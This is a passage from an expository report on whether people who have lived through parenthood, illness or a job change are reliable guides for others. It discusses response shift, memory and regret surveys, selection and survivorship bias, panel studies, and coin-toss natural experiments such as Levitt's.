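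A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment worked would like to remove all three forms from the data. The woman of 31 would want to keep reprioritisation, because she is asking about it. Recalibration is still a distortion for her, since a mother's 7 and her own 7 may describe different lives. But a fall in the weight that mothers give to their careers is a finding about post-experience values, and a system that "corrected" for it would remove the information she wants.

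Some instruments directly measure how much weight people give to different areas of life. Sawatzky and colleagues describe one, the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, in which people name the five areas that matter most to them, rate how each is going, and divide 100 points among them by importance. A woman who gives her career 40 points at 31 and 15 at 41 has reported a change in priorities, even if her overall satisfaction is the same. Few surveys of parents include questions this specific.

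### Remembering life before

When parents compare their lives now with their lives before they had children, their answers depend on memory as well as on the scale. In a study of kidney transplant patients by Smith and colleagues (2008), summarised in the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective Forecasting* (2022), patients predicted before surgery that their quality of life a year later would be about 25 points higher on a 100-point scale. Their ratings rose by 15. Afterwards, they remembered their quality of life before the transplant as much lower than they had rated it at the time.

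The gain that patients remembered was therefore larger than the gain in their ratings. For example, a patient might rate her life at 55 before the operation and 70 after it, but later remember the 55 as a 45. She would then tell the next patient that the transplant raised her rating by 25 points. If patients on the waiting list also expect a 25-point gain, her report would seem to confirm their forecast, even though both are 10 points too high.

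That conclusion assumes that the first rating was correct, but Bill thinks his earlier rating was the mistaken one. Researchers who study response shift use the same comparison to detect recalibration, a change in the standard patients judge by. In the "then-test", patients re-rate their earlier state after treatment, and any difference from their original rating counts as recalibration. Smith's patients could have misremembered life on dialysis, or they could have remembered it well but judged it by a new standard after living with a working kidney. The two ratings alone can't show which happened. It would help to ask questions whose answers someone else can check, such as how many days a month the patient had been too tired to leave the house. If patients get those wrong in the same direction, faulty memory explains the difference.

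People also tend to judge a past experience by only parts of it. Happier Lives Institute describes a study in which colonoscopy patients judged their total pain largely by the worst moment and the last few minutes. If parents do something similar over twenty years, a good relationship with an adult son could affect how a mother judges the years when he did not sleep. The best protection is to question the same people before and after the experience, as the transplant study did. For migration, the difference between remembered and measured change affects the conclusion, as the worked example later in the report explains.

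### Justifying the cost, and admitting regret

Parents have a motive to think well of their decision to have children. Richard Eibach and Steven Mock tested whether this motive affects how parents describe parenthood in *Idealizing Parenthood to Rationalize Parental Investments* (2011). All 80 parents in their first experiment read an estimate that raising a child to 18 would cost an American family more than $190,000. Half also read that grown children often help their ageing parents with money and practical support. The parents who read only about the cost agreed more strongly with idealising statements, for example that nothing in life is more rewarding than raising a child. In a second experiment, parents who read only about the cost also reported enjoying time with their children more and planned to spend more leisure time with them.

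Eibach and Mock explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having paid heavily for something that might not have been worth it, which people relieve by raising their opinion of it. A reminder of the cost may instead make parents think about why they paid it, and the reasons that come to mind may be true. The experiments show that similar parents give a more favorable account under one prompt than under another, but not which account is closer to the truth or how much parents exaggerate in everyday reports. The woman of 31 also can't simply discount what parents say, because people who stayed childless have a choice to justify too. If both groups exaggerate equally, the comparison between them could still be right.

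Unlike self-justification, social pressure can change what a parent admits without changing what she believes. For *Regretting Motherhood* (2015), Orna Donath interviewed 23 Israeli mothers who all said they would not become mothers if they could choose again knowing what they now knew. Many insisted that they loved their children but regretted motherhood itself. A mother who feels this way may well truthfully answer "no" when an interviewer asks whether she regrets her children.

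Interviews with 23 women who had agreed to talk about regret can't establish how common it is. Konrad Piotrowski's *How Many Parents Regret Having Children* (2021) put the figure at between 10 and 14 per cent in two Polish samples. Some parents in those samples presumably hid their regret, and survey researchers can estimate how many do so with a list experiment. Half the parents, chosen at random, see four innocuous statements and say only how many of them are true. The other half see the same four plus "I regret having had children". If the averages are 2.10 and 2.25, the difference means that about 15 per cent of parents regret it, although none of them has had to say so individually. If only 10 per cent of similar parents admit regret when asked directly, about a third of those who feel it don't admit it.

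Online anonymity lowers the pressure as well, so a chatbot's training text may contain regret that an interviewer would never hear. (Parents who do not answer surveys at all, or drop out of them, are a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

### Patients and the people who imagine being patients

The longest-running dispute about whether to believe people who have lived an experience concerns illness. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), compared patients whose blood a machine had to filter several times a week with healthy people. They used ecological momentary assessment, in which people record their mood repeatedly in the course of ordinary life, so that nobody has to sum up a month from memory. Happier Lives Institute gives the averages, on a scale from −2 to +2:

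| | Own mood | Predicted mood in the other group's position |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis patients | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Healthy people | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The two groups felt about the same, yet each expected health to make a large difference. An earlier study by Walsh and Ayton found a similar gap for conditions including diabetes, asthma and epilepsy. On a scale from 1 to 9, patients rated their happiness at 5.9 and healthy people rated theirs at 6.3, but the healthy people guessed that patients would be at 3.9.

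Most psychologists who work on this conclude that outsiders misimagine illness, picturing the diagnosis and the machine but overlooking the television, the grandchildren and the fact that people get used to things. But the patients may instead have recalibrated their ratings, so that someone who has had many bad days calls a mood pleasant that she would once have called flat. Recalibration could make both sets of predictions in the table correct. The healthy people's −0.4 and the patients' 0.7 would be the same mood on two scales, and so would the healthy people's 0.8 and the patients' 1.2. The patients' values may also have changed, so that they are content with a life their former selves would have had good reason to dislike.

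Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005, summarised by Walsh and Ayton) gave people exercises before asking them to predict life with a disability or illness. Exercises that had them think more broadly about the rest of life had little effect, but exercises that had them think about how people adapt brought their predictions closer to patients' reports. This suggests that at least part of the gap between predictions and reports comes from outsiders overlooking adaptation. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who think about getting used to an illness may expect their standards to fall as well as their mood to improve.

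The size of the gap is also evidence that recalibration doesn't explain all of it. In Walsh and Ayton's earlier study, the gap was two points on a nine-point scale. Assuming happiness ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5, that is 1.3 standard deviations, more than four times the typical recalibration in Sawatzky's review. The comparison is rough because many patients in that review were already ill when researchers first questioned them, and falling ill may shift standards more than treatment does.

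Recalibration would also have to happen with some conditions and not others. The Happier Lives Institute cites research finding that people with chronic pain reported lower life satisfaction than people with severe physical impairments, and argues that depression is harder to adapt to than paraplegia because it keeps intruding on attention. If illness automatically lowered everyone's standards, the ratings of people with chronic pain or depression should have recovered too.

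Riis and colleagues also found that healthy participants, when asked to estimate or recall their own average mood, put it lower than their momentary ratings did, while the patients were quite accurate about theirs. People who underrate their own ordinary moods will probably underrate a patient's, so some of the error in their forecasts has nothing to do with illness. The patients' accuracy also makes it unlikely that they overstated their happiness when they summed up their lives, unless they overstated it in their momentary ratings too.

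Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that many forecasting errors arise because people are asked how they will feel in general after an event but answer how they will feel about the event. For example, a healthy person may be right that she would hate dialysis, since patients may hate it too and still be in a fairly good mood most of the day. Wilson and Gilbert contested the analysis, and Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern remains after making the exclusions and recoding their critics had recommended. If Levine and colleagues are right, outsiders imagine illness better than the table suggests.

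A change in values is the hardest explanation to assess from these data, because the mood studies were not designed to measure what people care about. The patients evidently still wanted to be healthy, or at least expected to be happier if they were. But they may have come to care less about travel and more about an uneventful afternoon, which is the most important possibility for the 31-year-old woman.

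### Barnes on disbelieving disabled people

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks it is a mistake to habitually look for something wrong with such reports. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that a physical disability makes a person different but does not by itself make her worse off. On her view, it may be bad in some respects and good in others, as being a man or a woman may be, and much of the harm comes from how other people treat it. Part of her evidence is that many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are and would not want a cure.

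Critics usually reply that these are adaptive preferences, meaning that people who can't have something persuade themselves they never wanted it. Barnes answers that a preference isn't suspect merely because it fits the life someone has, since most people's preferences do. To call this preference adaptive in the damaging sense, critics must already assume that disability is bad for people, which the testimony was supposed to help settle. She compares the case with gay people who say they are happy to be gay in a society that makes their lives harder. Few people would now dismiss what they say as an adaptive preference. Discounting disabled people's word this way is an example of what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credit than she deserves.

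Health economists compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years they yield. The Happier Lives Institute points out that the quality weights often come from people imagining a condition they have never had.

Barnes's argument works well against critics who doubt a report only when it is surprisingly cheerful. Recalibration, faulty memory and self-justification are not unique to disabled people, and critics who invoke them so selectively are protecting a prior opinion. The argument works less well against someone who applies the same checks to everybody. The transplant patients remembered their old lives as worse than they had rated them at the time, and telling them so would not be unjust. The testimony is also mixed. The dialysis patients expected to be happier if healthy, and taking patients at their word means counting that answer too, although it seems to have been too optimistic.

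Much the same applies to mothers. Suppose they tell the woman of 31 that motherhood has made them care less about their careers and that they do not mind. Her own attachment to her career has also adapted to the life she has, so she would need some reason, other than disliking how they changed, to trust her own preferences and dismiss their reports as what people say when they cannot go back.

### Being told that something is good

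If Paul is right, even mothers who are sincere and remember accurately cannot pass on what motherhood is like. Harman, in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), replies that a woman who cannot imagine being a mother can still decide rationally by relying on other people's testimony about how valuable it is. Similarly, someone who has never tasted durian can learn from friends that it is worth trying, and can use that information without knowing how durian tastes.

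Philosophers disagree about whether people should accept judgements of value on trust. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a wise friend says so, partly because we expect people to understand the reasons for their moral beliefs. Deferring to a friend about an experience is easier to justify, since the friend has had access to something the listener lacks. Whether the woman should then treat the mothers' gladness as a reason to have a child is a separate question, covered in the section on her own choice.

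In one way, value is harder to report reliably. A mother who says "It was the best thing I ever did" is comparing her life with one she did not lead, and her answer depends on her memory of the years before and any need she feels to justify the years since. She is more reliable when she says that she turned down a post abroad last spring because of her son's school and has hardly thought about it since. From a report like that, the woman of 31 could infer what she herself might come to care about, though not whether motherhood is worthwhile.

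## Who is missing from the data

A mother can report accurately on her own life and still be a poor guide for the woman of 31. The mothers who describe motherhood are not a random sample of mothers, who are themselves not a random sample of women. Step 3 of the argument, that the people who report are representative of the people who would have a child, can therefore be false even if every report is true.

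### How parents come to differ from other people

Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to have an experience, so those who have it tend to differ from those who don't, in ways that may have little to do with the experience. *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?* reports that, in American surveys, parents scored higher than other people on happiness, life satisfaction and meaning in life. When the researchers adjusted for relationship status, only the difference in meaning remained, and it was small. People with partners tend to be happier and are also more likely to have children, so some of the parents' extra happiness in the first comparison probably came from having a partner.

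Selection on gains is self-selection in which the people who would benefit most from an experience are the most likely to choose it. For example, two women might be equally happy at 31 and stay equally happy if neither had children, but one would love being a mother and the other would find it a strain. If the first is more likely to have a child, mothers' reports will overstate how much the second would enjoy motherhood, and comparing how happy the two women were beforehand would not reveal this bias.

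Survivorship bias comes in later, when we hear from people who have had the experience only if they stayed in it, lived through it or answered the survey. A survey of working teachers, for example, misses everyone who tried teaching and left.

A formula separates selection on gains from other differences between parents and childless people. The raw gap between the two groups' average scores equals

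average effect + difference in starting points + share childless × (parents' average gain − average gain the childless would have had)

A group's starting point here is its average Y0, the score its members would have without children. The difference in starting points includes the effects of partners and cheerful temperaments. The last term measures selection on gains and is zero if both groups would gain equally.

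### A population of 100

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, everyone would rate their life at 6 without children. Parenthood would raise the rating by 2 points for 50 of them and lower it by 1 point for the other 50. Of those whose rating would rise, 80 per cent become parents, compared with 20 per cent of those whose rating would fall.

| | Would gain 2 | Would lose 1 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
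| Parents | 40 | 10 | +1.4 |
| Childless | 10 | 40 | −0.4 |
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | +0.5 |

The parents' average gain is (40 × 2 − 10 × 1) ÷ 50 = 1.4. The childless people would have averaged (10 × 2 − 40 × 1) ÷ 50 = −0.4 if they had had children, and the average for the whole population would have been (50 × 2 − 50 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0.5. In a survey, parents would average 7.4 and childless people 6. In the formula, that gap of 1.4 is the sum of the average effect (0.5), the difference in starting points (0), and the part due to unequal gains, 0.5 × (1.4 + 0.4) = 0.9. If the parents would have been at 6.6 without children, the gap would be 2.0, four times the average effect.

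An adviser, human or AI, who tells the 50 childless people that parents gained 1.4 points is right about parents, but the childless people would have lost 0.4 points on average if they had become parents. The average effect across the whole population is also positive, so even assigning children at random (the kind of remedy the next section covers) would not by itself produce the figure the childless people need.

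The 31-year-old woman doesn't belong to either row yet. If she had no idea how she would react, +0.5 would be a fair estimate. But if she is reluctant for the same reasons that kept the others childless, her reluctance is evidence that her figure is closer to −0.4. An adviser who treats her reluctance as ignorance and tries to overcome it with parents' testimonials ignores that evidence.

All this assumes that people's choices are related to what they would gain. If people had no idea how much they would gain, as Paul's argument might suggest, and nothing else linked their gains to their choices, half of each group would have children and all three averages would be 0.5. So Paul's scepticism, if it is right, removes one objection to relying on parents' reports. But choices and gains could be linked even without foresight. For example, a reliable partner or a good income may make someone more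 likely both to have children and to enjoy them.

Researchers cannot observe what childless people would have gained from having a child, but they can check whether parents who gained more from a first child were more likely to have a second. *Parental Well-being Surrounding First Birth as a Determinant of Further Parity Progression* covers 2,016 German parents. In the year of the first birth, parents who went on to have another child were 0.20 points above their earlier level of life satisfaction, and those who did not were 0.12 points above theirs. A year later, the first group was 0.08 points below its earlier level and the second was 0.18 points below. The differences are small on a scale from 0 to 10, but they are in the direction expected from selection on gains. A woman who asks mothers of two or three is therefore asking a group in which good first experiences are somewhat over-represented.

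Whether people wanted their children also seems to matter. *How a Mismatch Between Actual and Desired Fertility Relates to Well-Being* (Buchinger, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 23,843 people in Germany. Dolan (2026) reports in *Not having children isn't linked to lower happiness* that people with more children than they had wanted were less satisfied, while childless people, whether by choice or not, were about as happy as those who had the number they wanted. Wanting a child may therefore help predict how having one will turn out. But the data come from a single point in time, and some parents may say they wanted fewer children because things went badly.

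### Life satisfaction before and after a birth

In panel studies, researchers ask the same people the same questions year after year. They usually analyse the answers with a fixed-effects model, which compares each person with herself at other times. If a mother was just as cheerful before she had children, her cheerfulness does not count as evidence that children make people cheerful.

Myrskylä and Margolis (2014), in *Happiness*, applied this method to 4,513 people in Germany and 2,689 in Britain who had their first child while taking part in a panel. The baseline was each parent's own answers four to five years before the birth. The table gives the average change from that baseline, in points on a 0-to-10 scale.

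| | Germany (life satisfaction) | Britain (general happiness) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 years before | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| 1 year before | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Year of birth | +0.32 | +0.47 |
| 1–2 years after | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| 3–4 years after | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| 5–9 years after | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| 10 or more years after | +0.02 | +0.13 |

None of the changes after the year of birth is statistically distinguishable from zero. The averages also combine parents whose happiness changed in different ways. Those who had their first child by 22 tended to become less happy, while those who had their first at 35 or later stayed at or above their baseline.

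An earlier German study, *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008), followed about 3,100 people through a birth and found a less favourable course. Women were 0.18 points more satisfied in the first year, but 0.20 points less satisfied when the child was two to three. Men showed no clear rise in the first year and were 0.19 points less satisfied when the child was three to four. Four to five years after the birth, men were still 0.16 points below the baseline and women about 0.12 below, though the women's figure is less certain. After that, neither sex differed detectably from the baseline, and Clark and colleagues conclude that parents adapt fully.

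*Rational transformative decision-making*, a philosophy paper, cites this study and a British one as evidence that parents' satisfaction is still below its earlier level years later. The German figures support this while the child is between two and five, but not in the longer run. Clark and colleagues compared the years after a birth with all the earlier years, including the unusually happy one just before it. This makes the later years look worse, and probably also explains part of the difference from Myrskylä and Margolis.

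The same question arises with *Mental health penalties of having a child*, which found in Chinese panel data that women's life satisfaction fell after a first child and had not recovered ten years later, while men's hardly changed. The paper used the year before the birth as its baseline, and with that baseline the German average in the table would also show a lasting fall, of about 0.28 points. It is unclear how much of the Chinese result the choice of baseline explains, since the men had the same baseline and showed no fall.

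Overall satisfaction can return to its old level while a part of life gets worse. Rodríguez Moro and Román (2026) found in *Children, Household Specialization and Relationship Quality* that the quality of British couples' relationships fell by about half a standard deviation after a first birth and stayed lower for at least seven years. The fall was similar for mothers and fathers. So a parent whose satisfaction is back at baseline may be getting it from different things than before, and that change is closer to what the woman of 31 wants to know.

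### What following the same people leaves uncorrected

Fixed effects remove whatever stays constant about a person, but not what changes around the time of the birth. Satisfaction in the table rises before the birth, and Myrskylä and Margolis suggest that the rise may partly reflect finding a partner or being in a relationship that is going well. Huebener and Odermatt (2025) add in *The Wished-For Children* that panels usually don't record changes in career aspirations or partnership stability.

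Career aspirations are particularly hard to predict for the woman of 31. Bensnes, Huitfeldt and Leuven (2026), in *Reconciling Estimates of the Long-Term Earnings Effect of Fertility*, found that women tend to have children as their earnings level off. A before-and-after comparison therefore overstates the child's effect, because some of the levelling off would have happened anyway. If ambition follows a similar course, mothers who say they stopped caring about promotion after the birth may have the timing right but be mistaken in thinking that the birth caused the change.

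Some researchers compare people who have a first child now with people who have one later. *Identification of Child Penalties* (2026) shows that these groups differ too. In Britain, people who delayed parenthood had stayed in education longer and had better-educated fathers. In Germany, they also scored higher on cognitive tests, but they took the tests after the birth, so parenthood may have affected the scores.

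A person's earlier self becomes a worse comparison as more time passes. *Parenthood and Women's Subjective Well-being in a Low-income, High-fertility Context* makes this point about fixed-effects methods in general, which require a person's other characteristics to stay stable. A woman's values at 31 are not her Y0 at 45 (the values she would hold at that age if she had not had a child), because those fourteen years would have changed her anyway.

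Comparing parents with childless people of the same age helps separate the effects of parenthood from those of ageing. Humboldt University of Berlin's *Long-term psychological study* describes research that followed people for nearly 25 years on average and compared parents only with childless people who had been very similar in money, work, health and social circumstances before the first birth. The two groups were about equally satisfied across almost the entire lifespan. The university goes too far in claiming that this design ensured any differences were due to parenthood, because researchers can match people only on what was recorded. Two people with the same income and health may still expect very different things from a child.

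Even a flawless panel study of parents would not show how childless people would have fared as parents. In the population of 100, following the 50 parents would measure their gain of 1.4 points exactly, but it would not show that the 50 childless people would have lost 0.4 points if they had become parents. Myrskylä and Margolis left out people who stayed childless, so their figures describe what happened to people who became parents and are not a forecast for someone inclined against having children.

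### How many parents regret it

The results of regret surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded, even though the question seems more direct. According to Science Norway, the 10 to 14 per cent in Piotrowski's Polish samples were parents who would not have children if they could choose again. Shtrauchler (2016) reports in *Regrets?* that the polling company YouGov asked 2,045 parents in Germany whether they would prefer a life without children if they could revisit the choice. Nineteen per cent of mothers and 20 per cent of fathers said yes.

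YouGov found that 8 per cent of parents in Britain currently regretted having children, most of them only to a small extent. In a separate survey, 4 per cent said they would have no children if they could do it again. Some parents apparently feel regret without wishing they had chosen differently, so neither question can replace the other.

Ivanski (2026) notes in *I love my children but, if I could go back in time* that researchers have almost always measured parental regret with a single yes-or-no question. In *I should not have had a child*, Piotrowski, Mikolajczak and Roskam (2023) put the usual estimates at 5 to 14 per cent of parents in developed countries. They developed a scale of twelve statements instead, each of which parents rate from 1 to 5. One statement is that life would be better without a child, and another is that the parent feels sad about the life they could have had.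 A parent could easily agree with the second statement but not the first.

Whatever the wording, these are percentages of parents. In the population of 100, 10 of the 50 parents are worse off, but 40 of the 50 childless people would have been worse off as parents. If everyone judged their own case correctly, a survey would find that 20 per cent of parents regretted having children, while 80 per cent of the childless would have regretted it had they become parents. A low regret rate is therefore much more reassuring to someone who resembles the parents than to someone who doesn't.

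### People who left, died or did not answer

An accountant thinking of becoming a teacher needs to hear from people who left teaching as well as those who stayed, because a survey of current teachers has survivorship bias. Suppose 100 accountants retrain as teachers. Five years later, 60 are still teaching and rate the work at 8 out of 10. The other 40 have left, and would have rated it at 4. A survey of those still teaching would find an average of 8, but the average for all 100 is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. The survey might also show that people came to care more about their pupils than about pay, and leave out what the other 40 came to value, which may have been quiet evenings.

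Parents cannot resign in the same way, but surveys that identify parents by the children in their household can miss those who no longer live with them. People also drop out of panels, which Clark and colleagues did not address. Myrskylä and Margolis found that 87.8 per cent of new parents stayed in the sample for the next three years, compared with 90.7 per cent of people who had no birth, and concluded that dropout was unlikely to be a large source of bias. The similar rates are only partly reassuring. If the missing 12.2 per cent had lost one point more than the parents who stayed, the true average would be about 0.12 points lower than the observed one, a larger difference than any of the German changes after the year of birth.

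The favourable results for older parents do not show what happened to people who waited too long to have a child, as Myrskylä and Margolis acknowledge. A woman of 31 who reads that parents over 35 do best, and decides to wait, might become one of them.

The problem is most serious in illness. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviews research on people who are conscious but have lost almost all physical function, usually after damage to the brainstem. Earlier studies had found these patients' quality of life to be better than relatives and carers assumed. In the best-known of these, a 2011 survey, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patients' association to take part. Ninety-one (54 per cent) replied, and 65 of them gave usable answers about their quality of life. Of these,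 47 (72 per cent) were happy and 18 were unhappy.

The survey is good evidence that people can live happily with locked-in syndrome, contrary to what many outsiders think. It is weaker evidence about how a new patient will fare, because it could not include people who had died, it reached only members of an association, and most patients need a helper or special equipment to answer. Bruno and colleagues found that people who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappiest may have died earlier or stopped replying, and a survey at one point in time cannot separate these explanations.

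Following patients over time helps only if they remain in the study. In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, 67 people returned questionnaires in 2007, but only 46 reported their quality of life, and 39 did so in 2013. Among these respondents, the share living in an institution fell from 44 to 18 per cent. Some residents may have moved home, but others may have died or dropped out. The 2007 replies also showed more distress than the word "happy" suggests, with 27 per cent of patients having suicidal thoughts, although only two people reported a wish for euthanasia.

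Sometimes a patient's own choice determines whether she survives to report her experience. In *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 Polish patients who were locked in because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement. People with this disease usually reach that state only if they accept a ventilator, so the interviews leave out those who refused one because they expected such a life to be unbearable. Selection on gains and survivorship bias then both make the reports more favorable.

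### Corrections and what they assume

Weighting is the most common correction. If men made up half of the accountants who retrained but only a quarter of those who answered, researchers count each man's answer twice and each woman's as two-thirds of an answer. Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who answered are like those who did not. That assumption fails if unhappy men are less likely to answer than happy ones. Weighting also cannot help with selection on gains in the population of 100, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes those who would gain from those who would lose.

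Bounds require much weaker assumptions. Researchers calculate them by filling in the missing answers first with the worst possible values and then with the best. In the locked-in survey, 103 of the 168 people invited gave no usable answer about quality of life. The share of those invited who were happy would be 28 per cent (47 of 168) if all 103 were unhappy, and 89 per cent if all 103 were happy. The true share must lie between these limits, provided that the 65 usable answers are correct. This range is too wide to help a patient much, but it shows how much the 72 per cent estimate depends on assumptions about people who did not answer.

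An extra assumption can narrow the range. In the earlier example of 200 women with identical answers, the 100 who became mothers rated career ambition at 4 on average. The other 100 could have ended up anywhere from 0 to 10, so the average for all 200 lies between 2 and 7. If we assume that the women who stayed childless would have cared about their careers at least as much as the mothers do, the lower limit rises to 4. The true average was 5. The assumption is plausible, but the mothers' answers cannot confirm it.

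Selection models, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, give a single estimate instead of a range. They model who answers as well as what people answer, and allow the two to be related. In the simplest version,

average among those who answer = average among everyone + ρ × σ × λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers, ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and her willingness to give it, and λ grows as the response rate falls. With a response rate of 54 per cent, λ is about 0.74. If σ is 2 points and ρ is 0.5, those who answer will average about 0.7 points above everyone invited.

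ρ is hard to estimate because nobody knows what the people who didn't respond would have said. Researchers need something that affects whether people answer but not what they would answer, such as a randomly assigned number of reminders. If extra reminders bring in less happy people, the model predicts that those who never reply are even less happy. The model also assumes a particular distribution, usually the normal (bell-shaped) one, and its estimates can be badly wrong if that assumption fails.

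The same model can correct for who has a child, but researchers would need something that affects whether a woman becomes a mother without otherwise affecting what she comes to value. Income, a partner's wishes and religious belief don't qualify, because each could shape her values directly.

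## What lotteries and natural experiments can show

A coin toss would meet that requirement. If a coin decided which women in a large group had children, the mothers and the other women would start out about equally happy and equally keen on children. The later difference between them would then be the average effect of having children. In the last section's population of 100, parents who had chosen for themselves gained 1.4 points, but if everyone had obeyed a coin, the difference would be the average effect of 0.5.

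No ethics committee would let researchers assign children by coin, so they look for weaker kinds of chance, such as a coin that people are free to ignore, a lottery prize, or a fertility treatment that sometimes fails. When the chance event is not the researchers' own doing, economists call it a natural experiment. (New Zealand's ballot for Tongan migrants is one, and the section on migration covers it.)

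### When only some people follow the coin

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 people cannot decide whether to change jobs. A coin toss decides which half receive a prompt to change. Six months later, 56 per cent of the prompted people have changed jobs, compared with 45 per cent of the others. Mean happiness, on a scale from 1 to 10, is 6.22 among the prompted people and 6.00 among the others.

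Comparing everyone who changed jobs with everyone who stayed would bring self-selection back, because most of those who changed would have done so anyway. Comparing the prompted with the unprompted avoids this, but the difference of 0.22 understates what a new job does, because the prompt made no difference to most people. About 45 per cent would have changed without it, and 44 per cent stayed put in spite of it. The other 11 per cent changed because of the prompt. They are the compliers, people who have the experience if an assignment prompts them to and otherwise do not. If the prompt affects happiness only by getting people to change jobs, the compliers account for the whole difference, and their average gain must be

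(6.22 − 6.00) ÷ (0.56 − 0.45) = 0.22 ÷ 0.11 = 2 points

In general,

effect for compliers = difference in mean outcome ÷ difference in the share who have the experience

Economists call an assignment used this way an instrumental variable. They call the result a local average treatment effect because it applies only to the compliers. Nobody can list the compliers, because a prompted person who took a new job may have done so because of the prompt or may have been about to resign anyway.

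The formula depends on several assumptions, and each can fail.

- The assignment has to be random. It would not be if people who disliked the result tossed again and reported only the second toss.
- The assignment has to change what people do. If it barely does, the formula divides by a number close to zero and turns a chance difference in happiness into an enormous effect.
- The assignment must affect the outcome only through the experience. Someone who ignores the prompt may feel guilty, and someone who obeys may be relieved that the decision is over. If the prompt by itself raised everybody's happiness by 0.05 points, the estimate would be too high by 0.05 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.45 points.
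- Nobody may do the opposite of what the assignment tells them. Suppose 13 per cent are compliers who gain 1 point, and 2 per cent are contrary people who change jobs only if nobody prompts them, and lose 4.5 points when they do. The prompt still raises the share who change by 11 percentage points, and it raises mean happiness by 0.13 × 1 + 0.02 × 4.5 = 0.22. The formula gives 2 points, although the compliers gained only 1.
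- One person's assignment must not affect another person in the study. A man who resigns because of a coin may change his wife's life too, and she may have tossed one herself.

Researchers can count how many people the prompt influenced, but they mostly have to argue that the other assumptions hold. They also need answers from both groups at the end, and the people who don't answer must not differ between the groups in a way that biases the comparison.

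### Coin tosses for major decisions

Steven Levitt, an economist and co-author of the *Freakonomics* books, ran a real experiment of this kind, reported in *Heads or Tails* (2016). He set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. He recruited them mainly through the *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, as well as Reddit and newspaper articles. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year from January 2013.

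Visitors picked a question from a menu or wrote their own, rated their happiness, and estimated how likely they were to make the change. They could also name a friend or relative whom Levitt could question later. Heads meant they should make the change within two months, and tails meant they should leave things as they were for at least that long. Levitt asked people outside the experiment to rate how much each decision matters in a person's life. They rated quitting a job, ending a relationship and having a child as important, but not dyeing one's hair.

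The results for the important decisions were as follows. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from Levitt's standard errors.

| | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share who changed after heads | 11.1 percentage points | 11.2 percentage points |
| Happiness of those who changed, compared with those who did not | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Effect for compliers | +0.6 (−0.4 to 1.5) | +2.2 (0.9 to 3.4) |

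Levitt found that making an important change because of the coin toss left people about two points happier on a ten-point scale six months later. Under standard economic theory, the effect should be near zero, because a person torn between two options should do about equally well with either. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. The effect appeared to grow between two and six months, but this may be noise because the ranges for the two estimates overlap. For less important decisions, he found no clear effect at two or six months.

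The estimates for single decisions are much less reliable. The estimated effect of quitting a job is 5.2 points on a ten-point scale at six months, more than many people have room to gain. For moving house, the coin raised the share who had moved after two months by only 0.4 percentage points, and the formula produced an effect of 56 points.

The woman of 31 would look first at the 415 tosses on whether to have a child. Heads raised the share who said they had gone ahead by about 19 percentage points, more than for any other important decision that Levitt reports separately. The estimated effect on happiness at six months was −0.5 points, but with only 181 answers the range was −3.0 to 2.1, so it could be a large loss or a large gain. A bigger sample would not have helped her much, because six months is shorter than a pregnancy and hardly anyone who acted on the coin could have had a new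 baby by then.

The people who answered the follow-up surveys may also differ from those who did not. People made 8,026 tosses on important questions, but the six-month analysis includes only 2,874 of them, or 36 per cent. Some participants never received the second survey because the experiment had ended, and many others did not reply.

Levitt used the friends' answers to look for bias in who replied to the surveys. People whose friends said they had followed the coin replied to the two-month survey 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for those whose friends said they had not. He estimates that this difference could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour. A worse problem for the happiness result would arise if people who got heads tended to reply only when things had gone well. Among people whose friends thought them happier than average, 77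 per cent of those who got heads and 75 per cent of those who got tails replied at six months. Among the less happy, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent. These figures show no sign of that bias, but the check covers only people who named a friend who then replied. Only about 30 per cent named anyone, and they were more likely than the rest to complete a survey. Levitt also tried replacing people's own happiness ratings with their friends' ratings, but the resulting estimates of the complier effect were too imprecise to be useful.

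Levitt's participants were mostly young, educated and well disposed towards his work, and they liked the idea of consulting a coin about their lives. Still, the compliers among them are in one way a better guide for the woman of 31 than parents in general. They were undecided enough for a coin to sway them, and people who ask a friend or a chatbot whether to have a child are often undecided too. Levitt similarly argues that forcing randomly chosen couples to divorce would mostly show how divorce affects people who didn't want it, which is of little use to someone already thinking of leaving.

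In the journal version, *Heads or Tails* (2021), Levitt adds that people whose coin toss came up for change were more satisfied with their decisions six months later. Satisfaction with a decision is closer to endorsement than a happiness rating is, but neither measure shows whether someone who left a law firm now cares less about money.

### Lottery winners

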